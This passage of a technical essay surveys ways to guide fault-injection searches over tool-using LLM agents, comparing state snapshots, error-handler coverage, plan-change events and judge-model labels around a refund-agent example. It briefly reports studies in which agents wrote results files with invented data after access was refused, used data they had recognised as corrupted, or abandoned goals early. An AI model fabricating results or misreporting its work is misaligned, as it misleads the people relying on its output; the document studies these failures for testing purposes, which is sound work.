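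Even well-chosen fields make the signature too fine when the tester hashes them all together. Ten fields with three possible values each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Treating each field-value pair as a separate part of the signature, as AFL does with edges, leaves only 30 parts to discover, but some new combinations then go unnoticed. For example, if earlier runs have separately produced a paid refund and an open ticket, a run that produces both adds no new part. Hashing a few related fields as a group, such as the refund and ticket statuses, is a reasonable compromise.

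Agent benchmarks that compare states coarsely can easily miss unexpected changes. According to Pysklo and colleagues, τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline support tasks, checks the database against annotated goals but does not check unrelated data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested ToolSandbox, another benchmark with stored state, by adding a reminder that the user had not asked for. The benchmark's own goal checks still passed in all 12 runs, across four scenarios. Pysklo and colleagues fail a task if any change is neither listed as expected nor in an ignored field. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes two checks for its voice agent. One requires certain values at certain places in the final state, and the other protects unrelated records.

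A coverage signal can use the same division, keeping detailed fields for the tables that the task should change and recording only whether rows were added, changed or deleted in the others. An unwanted reminder would then produce a new signature even if nobody had predicted it, but only if the snapshot includes the table that stores it. The *Agent-Diff* replicas leave out internal side effects such as notifications because the agent cannot see them. That is fine for scoring an agent, but a fault search on such a replica could never find the stray notification for invoice 4711.

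### Repeated calls and repeated effects

Stored state is most useful when the calls don't match their effects. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured how often this happens when something interrupts a tool call. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Xu compared a full runtime, the program that carries out the model's requests, with three simpler ones. The full runtime writes each action to a ledger before sending it, gives the action an idempotency key, and checks the target after a crash. The target keeps its own separate record of every operation.

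Every configuration replayed the same 96 responses, which Xu had captured from two models on 24 constructed cases. In 200 trials with a known crash or replay, the full runtime never repeated an effect, while each simpler runtime did so in 117. A log of the model's requests would not show this difference, because the requests were the same in every runtime.

A supplementary experiment comes very close to Fault A. The target carries out the operation, and then the harness drops or delays the reply. Each simpler runtime repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full one in none. The results depended entirely on the type of operation:

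| Operation | Trials | Repeated effect with a simpler runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Add an alert | 32 | 32 |
| Create or overwrite a ticket | 34 | 34 |
| Move a case from one status to the next | 34 | 0 |

The status changes were safe because the target checked the old status first and rejected the second request. A repeated alert leaves an extra record, which a final snapshot can show. A repeated overwrite can leave the ticket as it was after the first one. A hash of the final values could therefore miss up to 34 of the 66 repeats, and only a log of writes would reveal them. Writing the same ticket twice may well be harmless. Xu counts operations at the target and does not estimate the damage.

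Another result supports including the scaffold's own records in the state. Xu switched off only the step that consults the target after a crash. In the 100 known trials where the crash came just after the effect, the target had carried out the operation, but the runtime's ledger still listed it as unfinished. There were no duplicates, so a snapshot of the target alone would have looked correct, but a later step that relied on the ledger could still have gone wrong.

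The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its only author, Xu, also built the runtimes and the target. The 7,513 trials on each of two platforms reuse the same 24 cases. Because the model never reacts to a fault, the results are better evidence about the software around the model than about agents. The mechanism is simple enough that it should occur in other systems, but the rates may differ.

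Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found evidence of the opposite case, in which the calls change but the state does not. They replayed recorded tool calls for 206 shopping, support and travel tasks, three times each, and altered the writes. Duplicating a write changed the final state in 138 of 618 runs (22 per cent), and omitting one changed it in 354 (57 per cent). A duplicated call would typically count as new under a signature of tool-call pairs, while a search using final-state signatures would discard most of the runs with duplicated writes. The search would avoid many harmless repeats but would also miss an agent's tendency to repeat itself, which does no harm when the tool sets a cart quantity to 2 but a lot of harm when it makes a payment.

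### ASA-Fuzz and the choice of state variables

Fuzzers for ordinary software used state feedback before anyone applied it to agents. Yin, Chen and colleagues mention two in *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* (2026). IJON (2020) adds state annotations to the feedback. SGFuzz (2022) tracks state variables during a run, arranges their changes in a tree, and favours inputs that reach new parts of it. The usual difficulty is working out which of a program's many variables matter, a job Yin and colleagues gave to a language model.

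Their tool, ASA-Fuzz, first has GPT-5.1-Codex read the program's source code and describe how the program behaves. The model then selects variables and the places in the code where their values should be logged, and a smaller model inserts the logging instructions. The tool combines the logged values with five operators. The examples translate them to the refund agent:

| Operator | What it records | Possible use for refunds |
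|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Whether a condition holds | Total refunded exceeds the order total |
| Value | The latest value of a variable | Ticket status at the end |
| Sum | The total of all logged values | Amount refunded |
| Counter | How often a condition was true | Number of refunds above zero |
| Set | All the different values seen | Every status the ticket passed through |

The last two operators include some of the run's history in the signature without storing every visited state. A run that closes the ticket, reopens it and closes it again ends with the same status as an ordinary run, but its set of statuses may be larger.

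The rest of the loop resembles AFL's, with the combined state as a single-value signature. ASA-Fuzz takes the most recent find first, which pushes the search towards long sequences. The model also writes the mutation operators, small Python functions that use the current state to construct valid inputs. It chooses a second group of variables for these functions, since a variable that helps recognise novelty may not help construct an input.

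Yin and colleagues tested ASA-Fuzz on one program, a chess variant written for a security competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The user plays both sides by typing coordinates. The model chose the 64 squares of the board and the player to move as the state. ASA-Fuzz and three other fuzzers started from the same seven inputs and ran for two hours.

| | ASA-Fuzz | AFL++ | SGFuzz | Fuzz4All |
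|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different boards found | Over 100,000 | 929 times fewer | Under 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Median number of effective moves | About 25 | About 3 | About 2 | About 7 |
| Code edges covered | About 450 | About 470 | Not stated in numbers | About 300 |
| Inputs in the corpus | 34,697 | 732 | 15,031 | 2,120 |

Fuzz4All uses a language model to write inputs but has no access to the state of the board. AFL++ covered slightly more code than ASA-Fuzz, although it rarely got past the opening moves. Yin and colleagues think AFL++ mostly explored the code that rejects bad input. This is strong evidence that edge coverage can be a poor measure of progress through a program's states.

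The ASA-Fuzz result is weaker evidence for the state signal itself. ASA-Fuzz keeps inputs because they produce new boards, so the number of boards measures what the method optimises. It also has mutation operators that encode how a knight moves, which the other fuzzers lack. Yin and colleagues report no version of ASA-Fuzz that combines these operators with ordinary edge feedback. SGFuzz also tracks state but did badly, which they attribute to its inability to produce legal moves. That explanation suggests the operators contributed much of ASA-Fuzz's gain. They also report no repeated runs.

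The program contains a known bug that would have been a better test. It checks a white knight's move before checking the edge of the board, so a knight can move to the square (7, 8), one row too far. This overwrites a pointer used to display the board, and the next display command makes the program jump to the wrong address. The deeper games brought ASA-Fuzz closer to the conditions for the bug, but Yin and colleagues do not report that any fuzzer triggered it. The knight operator they print accepts only destinations on the board, so it cannot make the necessary move, though another operator might.

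The example also shows that a model can choose poor variables. It selected the number of white and black pieces to guide mutation, and wrote a rule for positions in which Black has fewer. In this variant, pieces that collide swap places instead of capturing, so the rule should never apply. An unhelpful variable wastes some effort, but omitting a necessary one does more damage because the search then treats different situations as the same state. Yin and colleagues call this state aliasing. They plan to address it in ASA-Fuzz by having a model review the search when no new state has appeared for some time. The model could then add variables to the signature, but they did not test this.

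For an agent, a model could read the database schema and the tools' code once and propose fields for the signature. ASA-Fuzz's setup used about 1.25 million input tokens and 105,000 output tokens, roughly as many as a dozen long agent runs. After that, extracting a signature needs no model. The small number of runs is a larger obstacle. ASA-Fuzz kept more than 34,000 inputs in two hours, while a worker that needs two minutes per agent run completes 60 in that time. A search that small can use perhaps a few dozen distinctions, so a signature that separates 100,000 refund databases would be far too fine. A tester can check the proposed fields on known cases before the search. They should give Faults A and B different signatures, and a rerun of the ordinary refund the same signature as the original.

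## Error-handling code that runs around the model

After Fault A, the orders database contains two refunds because retry code in the scaffold repeated the payment, but the database doesn't show this cause. Error-handling code like this runs only when something goes wrong, which is what a fault search tries to bring about. Because it is ordinary code, a tester can count its branches much as AFL counts edges.

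### The handlers in a scaffold

A handler is a piece of scaffold code that deals with one kind of trouble. Most scaffolds contain several of these eight:

| Handler | What sets it off | What it usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with back-off | A temporary error | Repeats the call after a growing pause |
| Timeout | A call that takes too long | Abandons the call |
| Parse failure | Text in the wrong format, from a tool or the model | Asks again or reports an error |
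| Schema rejection | Readable data with a missing field or wrong type | Refuses the data |
| Context truncation | A conversation too long for the model | Drops or summarises older messages |
| Step limit | Too many calls | Ends the run |
| Fallback tool | A tool that keeps failing | Calls a substitute |
| Hand-over | A problem the agent may not settle alone | Passes the task to a person |

The settings vary a lot between agents. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes a set-up of mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent that works only through shell commands. This set-up abandons a command after 120 seconds and ends a turn after 120 commands, 2,400 seconds, five dollars or three malformed responses in a row. OpenCode, the other agent in the study, has no built-in limit on steps or cost. Rombaut (*Inside the Scaffold*, 2026) compared the source code of 13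 coding agents and found seven strategies for context truncation alone.

Some handlers belong to libraries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) lists several, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and a function in the OpenAI Agents SDK that turns a tool's exception into a message to the model. The OpenAI and Anthropic client libraries also retry some server errors by default. A tester who measures coverage only in the scaffold's own files will miss these retries. If the model itself calls `find_order` again, no retry handler runs, so the repeat appears only in the log of tool calls.

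### Counting branches and spans

The refund agent's retry code might look like this in Python:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        reply = call_tool(name, args, timeout=30)
        break
    except TimeoutError:
        sleep(2 ** attempt)
else:
    hand_over_to_person()
```

A call can go through this loop in three ways: the first attempt succeeds, a later attempt succeeds, or all three attempts time out and a person takes over. Branch coverage distinguishes these cases because each takes a different set of branches. It does not distinguish one timeout from two, though bucketed branch counts would. It also doesn't show which tool timed out, because every tool goes through the same loop.

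Standard coverage tools can record which branches of the error-handling code run. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) used the `coverage` package for Python agents and the coverage feature of the test runner Vitest for TypeScript agents. For a fault search, the tester would start the tool before each run and afterwards save only the branches inside error handlers, so that a new branch in the logging code would not count as a discovery.

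The alternative is to record trace spans. A span records one operation, with its start, end and named attributes, and spans nest to form a trace of the whole run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records these traces in the open OpenTelemetry format and injects faults at the same places. The developer marks the boundaries in an existing system, and the tool creates a span for the session, each phase of the work, each agent's step, each message between agents, each tool call and each model call. A tool-call span contains the tool's name, a call identifier and optionally a hash of the arguments.

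The tool can inject faults at four of these boundaries:

| Boundary | Available faults |
|---|---|
| Sending a message to another agent | Delay, drop, truncate |
| Receiving a message | Delay, drop |
| Tool call | Delay, tool not installed, timeout, malformed response |
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error, malformed response |

The last row is useful because a fault in a tool rarely reaches the code that deals with rate limits or unreadable model output.

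llmmas-otel does not create a separate span for an injected fault. It adds attributes such as `fault.type` to the ordinary span, so a faulty run keeps the same structure as a normal one. A tester who turns these traces into signatures has to remove the identifier of the fault rule first, or every new rule would produce a new signature whatever the agent did. The published attributes also do not include one for handlers. The tester would have to add an attribute such as `handler = retry` in each handler, which takes about one line, and write the comparison with earlier runs, which llmmas-otel doesn't yet offer.

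Seyedghorban and colleagues tried the tool on 30 programming tasks, with five runs per task and condition. They delayed one model call or one message by a second and measured how much longer the whole run took. Runs took 1.05 to 1.3 seconds longer on average in a small two-agent demonstration. In ChatDev, where several agents write software through a long conversation, the delayed model call added an average of 48 seconds (median 13.9) and the delayed message added 59 (median 6.6). They interpret this as a local disturbance that spreads through later steps. But a one-second pause doesn't change the text that the models read unless it triggers a timeout, and they don't report how much the length of fault-free runs varies, so some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation.

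### Why the fault belongs in the signature

A signature that lists only the handlers that ran has the same weakness as the call log. Fault A triggers the same retry handler as a harmless timeout of `issue_refund`, so the search discards Fault A if the archive already contains that timeout.

The search keeps a run in which the payment commits before the timeout if the signature is made up of pairs of fault type and handler. The injector can distinguish a timeout before the payment commits from one after it, although neither the scaffold nor the model can. "Timeout after commit, retry" is therefore a new pair, even though the retry handler has run before.

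Fault C triggers a different handler. The scaffold can't parse the reply from `find_order`, so it passes the text to the model with an error message. Both the handler and the pair are new. A mutated fault that garbles every reply from `find_order`, not just the first, may keep the agent asking until it reaches the step limit. This would add the pair "malformed reply, step limit" and give the search a more severe fault to build on.

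| Fault | Handler that runs | New handler? | New pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, refund paid but reported as a timeout | Retry | No | Yes |
| B, outdated policy | None | No | No |
| C, malformed order data | Parse failure | Yes | Yes |
| D, short delay | None | No | No |

Pairs of error and handler can also reveal that the wrong handler ran. Woo and colleagues built a layer that classifies tool errors by their wording and adds advice for the model. They tested its rules on the 1,176 explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools. The layer gave the right advice for 29.8 per cent of the errors, no advice for 66.3 per cent, and the wrong advice for 3.9 per cent. In the wrong cases, it mistook a permanent error for a temporary one and recommended a retry. An archive of handlers would soon contain the advice to retry, but the pair of a permanent error with that advice would still be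 new, and very likely a bug.

The drawback is that the fault type in each pair comes from the tester's own list. If the list treats a reply cut off after 200 characters and one cut off after 201 as different types, both will produce new pairs even if the agent behaves the same way. The types should be broad, and a fault that triggers no handler should add no pairs. Six fault types and eight handlers allow 48 pairs, and adding the five tools raises this to 240, although many of these combinations cannot occur.

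FIFUZZ, the fault fuzzer that takes the chain of calls into account, is the closest precedent. Jiang and colleagues tested it on nine widely used programs, including the text editor vim and the cryptography library OpenSSL, in three 24-hour sessions per program and configuration. It found 50 bugs, 46 of them in error handling, and those 46 came from only 18 failing operations in different contexts. A version that ignored context found 9 bugs. The full version also had a memory checker, which it needed to find at least one of its 50 bugs, but that advantage is too small to explain the gap.

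In FIFUZZ's runs with the memory checker, about 3 per cent of mutated fault sequences reached new code, compared with 0.02 per cent of mutated input files. A search could therefore still find something new in error handlers with fairly few attempts. The function where an operation failed usually handled the error correctly and reported it, and most of the bugs were in functions further up the call chain. An agent can fail in the same way when the scaffold catches an error properly but the model misuses the message.

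Jiang and colleagues did not test FIFUZZ without its coverage feedback, so their results support injecting faults by context more than they support the keep rule. A successor, EH-Fuzz, also changes the keep rule. Bai, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing Error Handling Code With Software Fault Injection and Error-Coverage-Guided Fuzzing* that code coverage does not properly reflect the context in which an error occurs, so they guide EH-Fuzz by "error coverage" instead. *HuntFUZZ* (2024) describes this as a measure of how many injection scenarios the fuzzer has tested. EH-Fuzz found 45 new bugs in nine programs and six kernel modules, including many that FIFUZZ missed. Counting pairs of faults and handlers applies much the same idea as error coverage to agents.

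### The case against code coverage

The main objection is that coverage of the scaffold's code captures little of the model's behaviour. After Fault C, the model may call `find_order` again, ask the customer for the order number, or invent an order and refund it. All three runs take the parse-failure branch, so they have the same signature, even though only the last is a serious failure. Huo and colleagues give a longer list of what statement and branch coverage leave out, including the agent's choice of tools, reasoning and use of memory, and changes in the environment.

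A small scaffold is also soon fully covered. If it has eight handlers, eight well-chosen faults can trigger all of them, and after that no run counts as new. Counting pairs only delays this.

Large scaffolds take much longer to cover. Xiong and colleagues measured how thoroughly the developers' own tests exercise ten popular agents, including OpenClaw, whose scaffold has more than 196,000 lines. On average, the tests ran 44 per cent of the lines and 41 per cent of the branches in code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads tool calls and passes them on. Line coverage of this code ranged from 5 per cent for RD-Agent to 93 per cent for Kimi Code. Much of the remaining code may belong to features that a given task never uses. If so, a fault search won't reach it either, because only a different task would run it.

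Xiong and colleagues also planted small bugs in this code. The tests detected an average of 34 per cent of them, which is lower than the share of lines the tests ran. Running a handler does not show that it works, so the oracle still has to check the outcome.

These figures also support the other side, since they show how much scaffold code goes untested. A test generator that Xiong and colleagues wrote for such code found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Reaching a handler is therefore worthwhile in itself. Recording handlers adds almost no overhead compared with a call to the model, and a fault-free run seldom triggers them, which should keep the noise floor low. The exceptions are context truncation, which any long run can trigger, and the handler for malformed model output.

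### How an error reaches the model

If the model reacted to an error the same way however the scaffold presented it, handlers would be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Woo and colleagues tested whether the presentation matters in three studies, and the first two covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of tool error, each with one correct response. After a temporary error, the model should repeat the call; after a fixable one, it should correct the arguments; and after a permanent one, it should stop and tell the user.

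The first study used 60 invented scenarios and six models. In one condition, the error stayed in the tool's reply, where most scaffolds leave it. In another, the scaffold removed the failed call and its reply and described the failure in a note at the end of the user's message. Woo and colleagues also tested both forms with an added sentence of advice. The table gives the share of correct next actions for two of the models, and each figure is based on 60 conversations.

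| Model and error | Error in tool's reply | Note, no advice | Note with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, permanent | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permanent | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B almost never tried again after a temporary error when the error was left in the tool's reply. With the note, it always tried again, but it also kept calling the tool in 40 per cent of the cases where it should have stopped. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always called the tool again, whatever the error.

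The second study kept the wording of the note and the advice fixed. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent error in 2 per cent of cases when the note replaced the failed call, and in all cases when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note followed as a new user message. This is strong evidence that the scaffold's handling of an error can determine what the model does next, but the effect varies by model. Without the two Llama models, the average difference between these two forms almost disappears.

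The third study tested the finished layer on whole tasks. The layer raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points with smaller models and 10.5 with larger ones, but made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet. Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent whose data service refused access. With the layer, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67 per cent of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50 per cent with Qwen3-32B, and wrote a results file with invented data in 33 per cent of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50 per cent with Qwen3-32B. Those runs covered only six tasks. The first two studies were run without random sampling, so they don't show how stable the effects are in normal use, and none of the studies included a leading commercial model.

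The results also support the objection to code coverage. When a temporary error was left in the tool's reply, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B repeated the call in 33 per cent of the scenarios and did something else in the rest. The scaffold did the same thing each time, so a record of which handlers ran could not have distinguished these runs.

A tester can make the signature more informative by recording what the handler passed to the model as well as which handler ran. Four values are enough for most scaffolds: nothing (as under Fault A), the original error, an error with advice, and a conversation without the failed call.

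Evidence from complete frameworks is weaker. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, ran 25 tasks on three agent frameworks with two open models, with and without faults drawn from real bug reports. After a failure, the framework that plans in rounds mostly switched to another tool, while agents built with LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK more often stopped using tools than tried again. LangChain's scores fell least. Iannillo and colleagues call the difference between frameworks only suggestive, partly because the planning framework made more calls and so averaged 8.6 faults per run, against 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for the OpenAI SDK.

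The most common outcome under faults, in 56 per cent of runs, was that the agent finished the task but gave a noticeably worse answer. The record of such a run would not contain a step limit or a hand-over, and if the fault was a wrong value in a normal format, as in Fault B, it would not contain any handler either.

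## Changes of plan and subgoal

A coverage signal based on changes of plan would distinguish runs where the refund agent responds to Fault C by looking up the order again from runs where it gives up on the refund and asks a person to take over. A record of error handlers can't make this distinction. The signal could also distinguish runs that end in the same state for different reasons. For example, the orders database contains no refund if the policy rules one out, if the agent hands the case over, or if the agent runs out of steps.

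No published search appears to use plan changes to decide which inputs to keep, so this signal is a proposal that has not been tested directly. The relevant evidence comes from studies of how agents plan and whether they follow their plans.

### Where to find the plan

Some agents write their plan in a to-do list, which they update through a tool, or in a plan file. The tester can save a copy after every write to get a series of versions for each run. Ticking off a finished step also changes the list, so the tester has to separate progress from changes of plan. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their taxonomy of agent actions in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. They class maintaining to-do lists as memory, and reserve "planning" for deciding what to do next, such as splitting a task into subgoals or modifying a plan.

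Other agents state their plan only in their messages. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for a judge model to find such a plan. The judge uses the first section labelled PLAN. If there is none, it infers the plan from the agent's thinking, planning sections or to-do list, and if it still finds none, it outputs "I cannot find a plan." Using a model for this takes more compute than reading a file, and the model can mislabel steps. Messages also often give only part of the plan. If the agent writes only "I'll ask the customer for the order number", the tester should treat this as an amendment to the last full plan. Otherwise, every step the message leaves out would look dropped.

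A tester could ask the agent to write its plan in a fixed format, but this changes the agent under test. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ran the same agents with and without a request for a plan. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the request raised Qwen3.6-35B's success rate from 17.9 to 22.3 per cent and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 38.4 to 36.0 per cent.

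If there is no plan to read, the tester can infer subgoals by splitting the trajectory into phases. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, did this for 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. Their rules assign each action to one of four main phases:

- **Navigation:** reading files and directories.
- **Reproduction:** writing and running new tests before the first edit to the application's code.
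- **Patching:** editing that code.
- **Validation:** writing or running new tests after the edit.

The same test command can therefore belong to reproduction or validation, depending on what came before it. Two annotators and the automatic rules agreed almost perfectly on 320 actions, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.99 (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The sample contained only the first action of each phase in the chosen runs, so it may have left out harder cases.

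Phases like these are most useful for coding agents, which often do everything through one shell tool. The refund agent has roughly one tool for each subgoal, so splitting its runs into phases would add little information beyond the list of tool names.

### From versions to events

The tester first maps every step to a fixed vocabulary, so that "issue refund" and "process the refund" both become `pay`. Without this, rewording a step would look like dropping it and adding another. The tester then compares each version of the plan with the previous one and records the differences as typed events:

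| Event | How the two versions differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step added | A step occurs only in the new version | Hand over to a person |
| Step dropped | An unfinished step occurs only in the old version | Read the policy |
| Steps reordered | The remaining steps are in a different order | Email the customer before updating the ticket |
| Step retried | A step that the agent has already tried is pending again | Look up the order again |
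| Step replaced | A new step should give the same result as a dropped one | Ask the customer for the order details instead of looking them up |
| Goal abandoned | A step that the task requires is gone, and no new step replaces it | Issue the refund |

Some agents delete steps once they have completed them, so the tester compares only unfinished steps. To detect reordering, the tester can number the remaining steps by their old positions and find the longest increasing subsequence. If a five-step plan ends with a ticket update and then an email, and the agent moves the email ahead of the ticket update, the positions become 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The longest increasing subsequence has four entries, so one step has moved. Liu and colleagues score the order of phases in the same way.

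Inferred subgoals have no successive versions to diff, so the tester compares the faulted run's phases with those of a fault-free reference run. A missing phase counts as dropped, and a return to an earlier phase counts as a retry. If a required phase is still missing when the run ends, the agent has abandoned that goal.

Suppose the refund agent first writes this plan: look up the order, read the policy, issue the refund, update the ticket, email the customer. Fault C garbles the order data, and the agent writes a new plan: hand over to a person, update the ticket, email the customer. The agent has dropped the order lookup and policy check, added a hand-over, and abandoned the refund. The tester has to decide whether the hand-over replaces the refund. A person may issue the refund later, but the new plan has no step for it, so "goal abandoned" is the better label.

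Because Fault C affects only the first call to `find_order`, a second lookup would have worked. The agent gave up too early, and the oracle marks the run as failed. If a mutated fault garbled every reply, giving up would be sensible, but the run would produce the same events. A search that tried this persistent fault first would already have those events in its archive and would discard Fault C, even though the agent behaves worse under Fault C. Pairing each event with the type of fault, as with error handlers, avoids this.

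The other three faults produce no events if the agent responds in the most likely way, because none of them gives the model a visible sign of trouble.

### Whether agents follow their plans

Oota and colleagues asked agents to choose a type of plan, write the plan, and then work through the task in an ordinary loop with the plan in view. A rule-based check matched the steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step that the check could score occurred in the planned order, though the agent could take extra actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, averaged over three repetitions:

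| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

In most of these settings, the agent followed its whole plan in fewer than half of its runs, but it could still have carried out most of the steps. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of carrying out each step would complete a six-step plan in about 26 per cent of runs (0.8⁶). On ALFWorld, where plans averaged about six steps, DeepSeek's results fit this rough model fairly well. The share of runs in which it followed the whole plan fell from 36.7 per cent for plans of four or five steps to 21.4 per cent for plans of six or seven. Gemma's share fell much more steeply, from 49.6 to 4.8 per cent,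 perhaps because longer plans went with harder tasks or because the agent ran out of actions.

The percentages also depend on how the check matches steps to actions, which is difficult even for people. On 100 ALFWorld runs, two human annotators agreed only weakly (κ = 0.35), and the check's agreement with them was about as weak (0.31 and 0.34). Labelling actions with Liu and colleagues' four phases was much easier, which supports using a small fixed vocabulary in a plan signal, although the two samples are hardly comparable.

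Liu and colleagues put the plans in the prompt, so their results concern instructions more than the agent's own intentions. The standard plan was to navigate, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. When the researchers left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still often reproduced the bug, though less consistently than when the models had no plan at all. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. So the plan had some influence, but habits the models probably learned in training could override it.

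Departing from the plan was not a reliable sign of failure either. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan more closely in the runs where they fixed the bug. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini, the difference in plan adherence between successful and failed runs was not statistically significant. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, which may well have been the right choice.

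Neither study included a leading commercial model, and better models may follow their plans more closely. Still, the gap between plans and actions is wide enough that a search should not count a plan change as real only because the agent reports one.

### Checking changes against actions

A simple safeguard is to count a plan change only if later tool calls or states change with it. If *E*(*t*) is the set of plan events in trajectory *t*, the signature becomes

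*f*(*t*) = { *e* ∈ *E*(*t*) : later calls or states confirm *e* }.

The evidence needed to confirm an event depends on its type. If the agent adds or retries a step, the matching call or state change must follow. If it drops a step that it carries out in the reference run, that step must stay undone. If it replaces a step, it must carry out the new step and not the old one. If it reorders steps, it must carry them out in the new order, and if it abandons a goal, the goal must still be unmet when the run ends.

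In the Fault C example, the agent never calls `issue_refund`, the database contains no refund, and the ticket now contains a request for a person. All the events pass. The signature would be empty if the agent had only reworded its list and then paid the refund as usual, or if it had written "hand over to a person" but still issued the refund.

That last run might deserve attention because the agent paid a customer after deciding not to. The tester could record such contradictions separately, but only for a few important steps such as payments. If the agents are as inconsistent as those in Oota and colleagues' study, recording every planned step that the agent didn't carry out would make a large share of runs look new.

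The check removes false changes but cannot recover those an agent makes without updating its list or mentioning them. Many of the departures that Oota and colleagues found were probably of this kind. Inferred subgoals can reveal these changes, and also work for agents that never write a plan, because they depend only on what the agent did. If an agent writes a plan in only some runs, the tester should treat a missing plan as having no events, so that the first written plan does not count as a discovery.

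The plan can still help after the check, even though every confirmed event already shows in the calls or states. Confirmed events group many call sequences under one label, so two hand-overs with different numbers of policy lookups count as the same. They also preserve the reason for an outcome. For example, a run can end without a refund because the agent abandoned the goal or because it reached the step limit. The two runs can leave identical databases, but a mutated fault is likely to affect them differently. Whether these benefits justify the extra work remains untested.

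### Replanning after tool failures

The closest existing measurement of plan changes under faults uses the agent's tool calls rather than its stated plan. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, the benchmark on which Woo and colleagues tested their error-handling layer. It contains 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. For each task, a model assembles a graph of tool calls, the software lists every valid path through it, and a model then writes the user's request. Because the valid paths are already listed, a change of route can be recognised from the calls alone.

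The tasks range from a single path to several branches with interchangeable tools or groups of tools. In tasks with alternatives, the fault affects whichever tool in a group the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The fault is either an error message or wrong data in a normal format, and it occurs on either the first call or every call to that tool. Zhu and colleagues count three responses as recovery: repeating the call after a temporary fault, switching to a valid alternative path, and stopping when the task has become impossible. These correspond to the events "retried", "replaced" and "goal abandoned".

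They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The table gives the average recovery rates among runs that encountered a fault, using a prompt that warned of faulty tools:

| Fault | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong data in a normal format | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Models do sometimes give up after one error, as in the Fault C example. In one published case, a date-conversion tool returns an error on the first call, and the failing model never calls it again. On single-path tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from such errors in 44 per cent of runs with the standard prompt and in 93 per cent with the warning.

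The prompt mattered even more when the right response was to stop. On single-path tasks with a permanent error message, the nine models succeeded in only 1 to 9 per cent of cases with the standard prompt. That prompt instructed them to complete every sub-task and did not mention stopping, so the low rates partly reflect the instructions. With the warning, which included advice on when to stop, Gemini's success rate rose from 9 to 60 per cent and Claude's from 6 to 21. A fault search should therefore use the prompt the agent will have in practice, because the agent could change its plans quite differently with another prompt.

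In one case with permanently wrong data, the failing model identified the data as corrupted but still passed it to the next tool. A signal based only on the model's messages could have recorded a change of plan that never happened, which is why the check against actions is necessary.

The low recovery rates for wrong data are a more basic problem for this signal, because an agent that doesn't notice a fault has no reason to change its plan. Zhu and colleagues also used wrong data that an agent could detect by common sense, such as a negative price or an update dated before the record was created. The outdated policy in Fault B contains no such clue, so plan changes would probably be even rarer.

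## Behaviour categories assigned by a judge model

In one of the ToolMaze cases, the model recognised that a tool had returned corrupted data and used the data anyway. The calls in such a run can look normal, no error handler runs, and the plan the agent carries out doesn't change. But a person or a judge model can tell what happened by reading the messages. If the judge has a category for "notices bad data but uses it", the search can keep the fault the first time a run falls into that category.

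A judge model works from the meaning of the text, so it can capture behaviour that the other four signals miss. But it makes mistakes, and in a search a mistaken label looks the same as a newly found behaviour.

### From trajectory to labels

A tester can turn a trajectory into a signature as follows:

1. Write a fixed list of categories and define each by something visible in the trajectory.
2. Give the judge the list and the trajectory, but not the oracle's verdict.
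3. For every category that applies, have the judge quote the passage that supports it.
4. Have a program check that the quotation really occurs in the trajectory, and delete the label if it doesn't.
5. Record one cell per category, filled or empty. The signature is the set of filled cells.

A run is new if it fills a cell that no earlier run has filled. The number of times the agent showed the behaviour doesn't matter.

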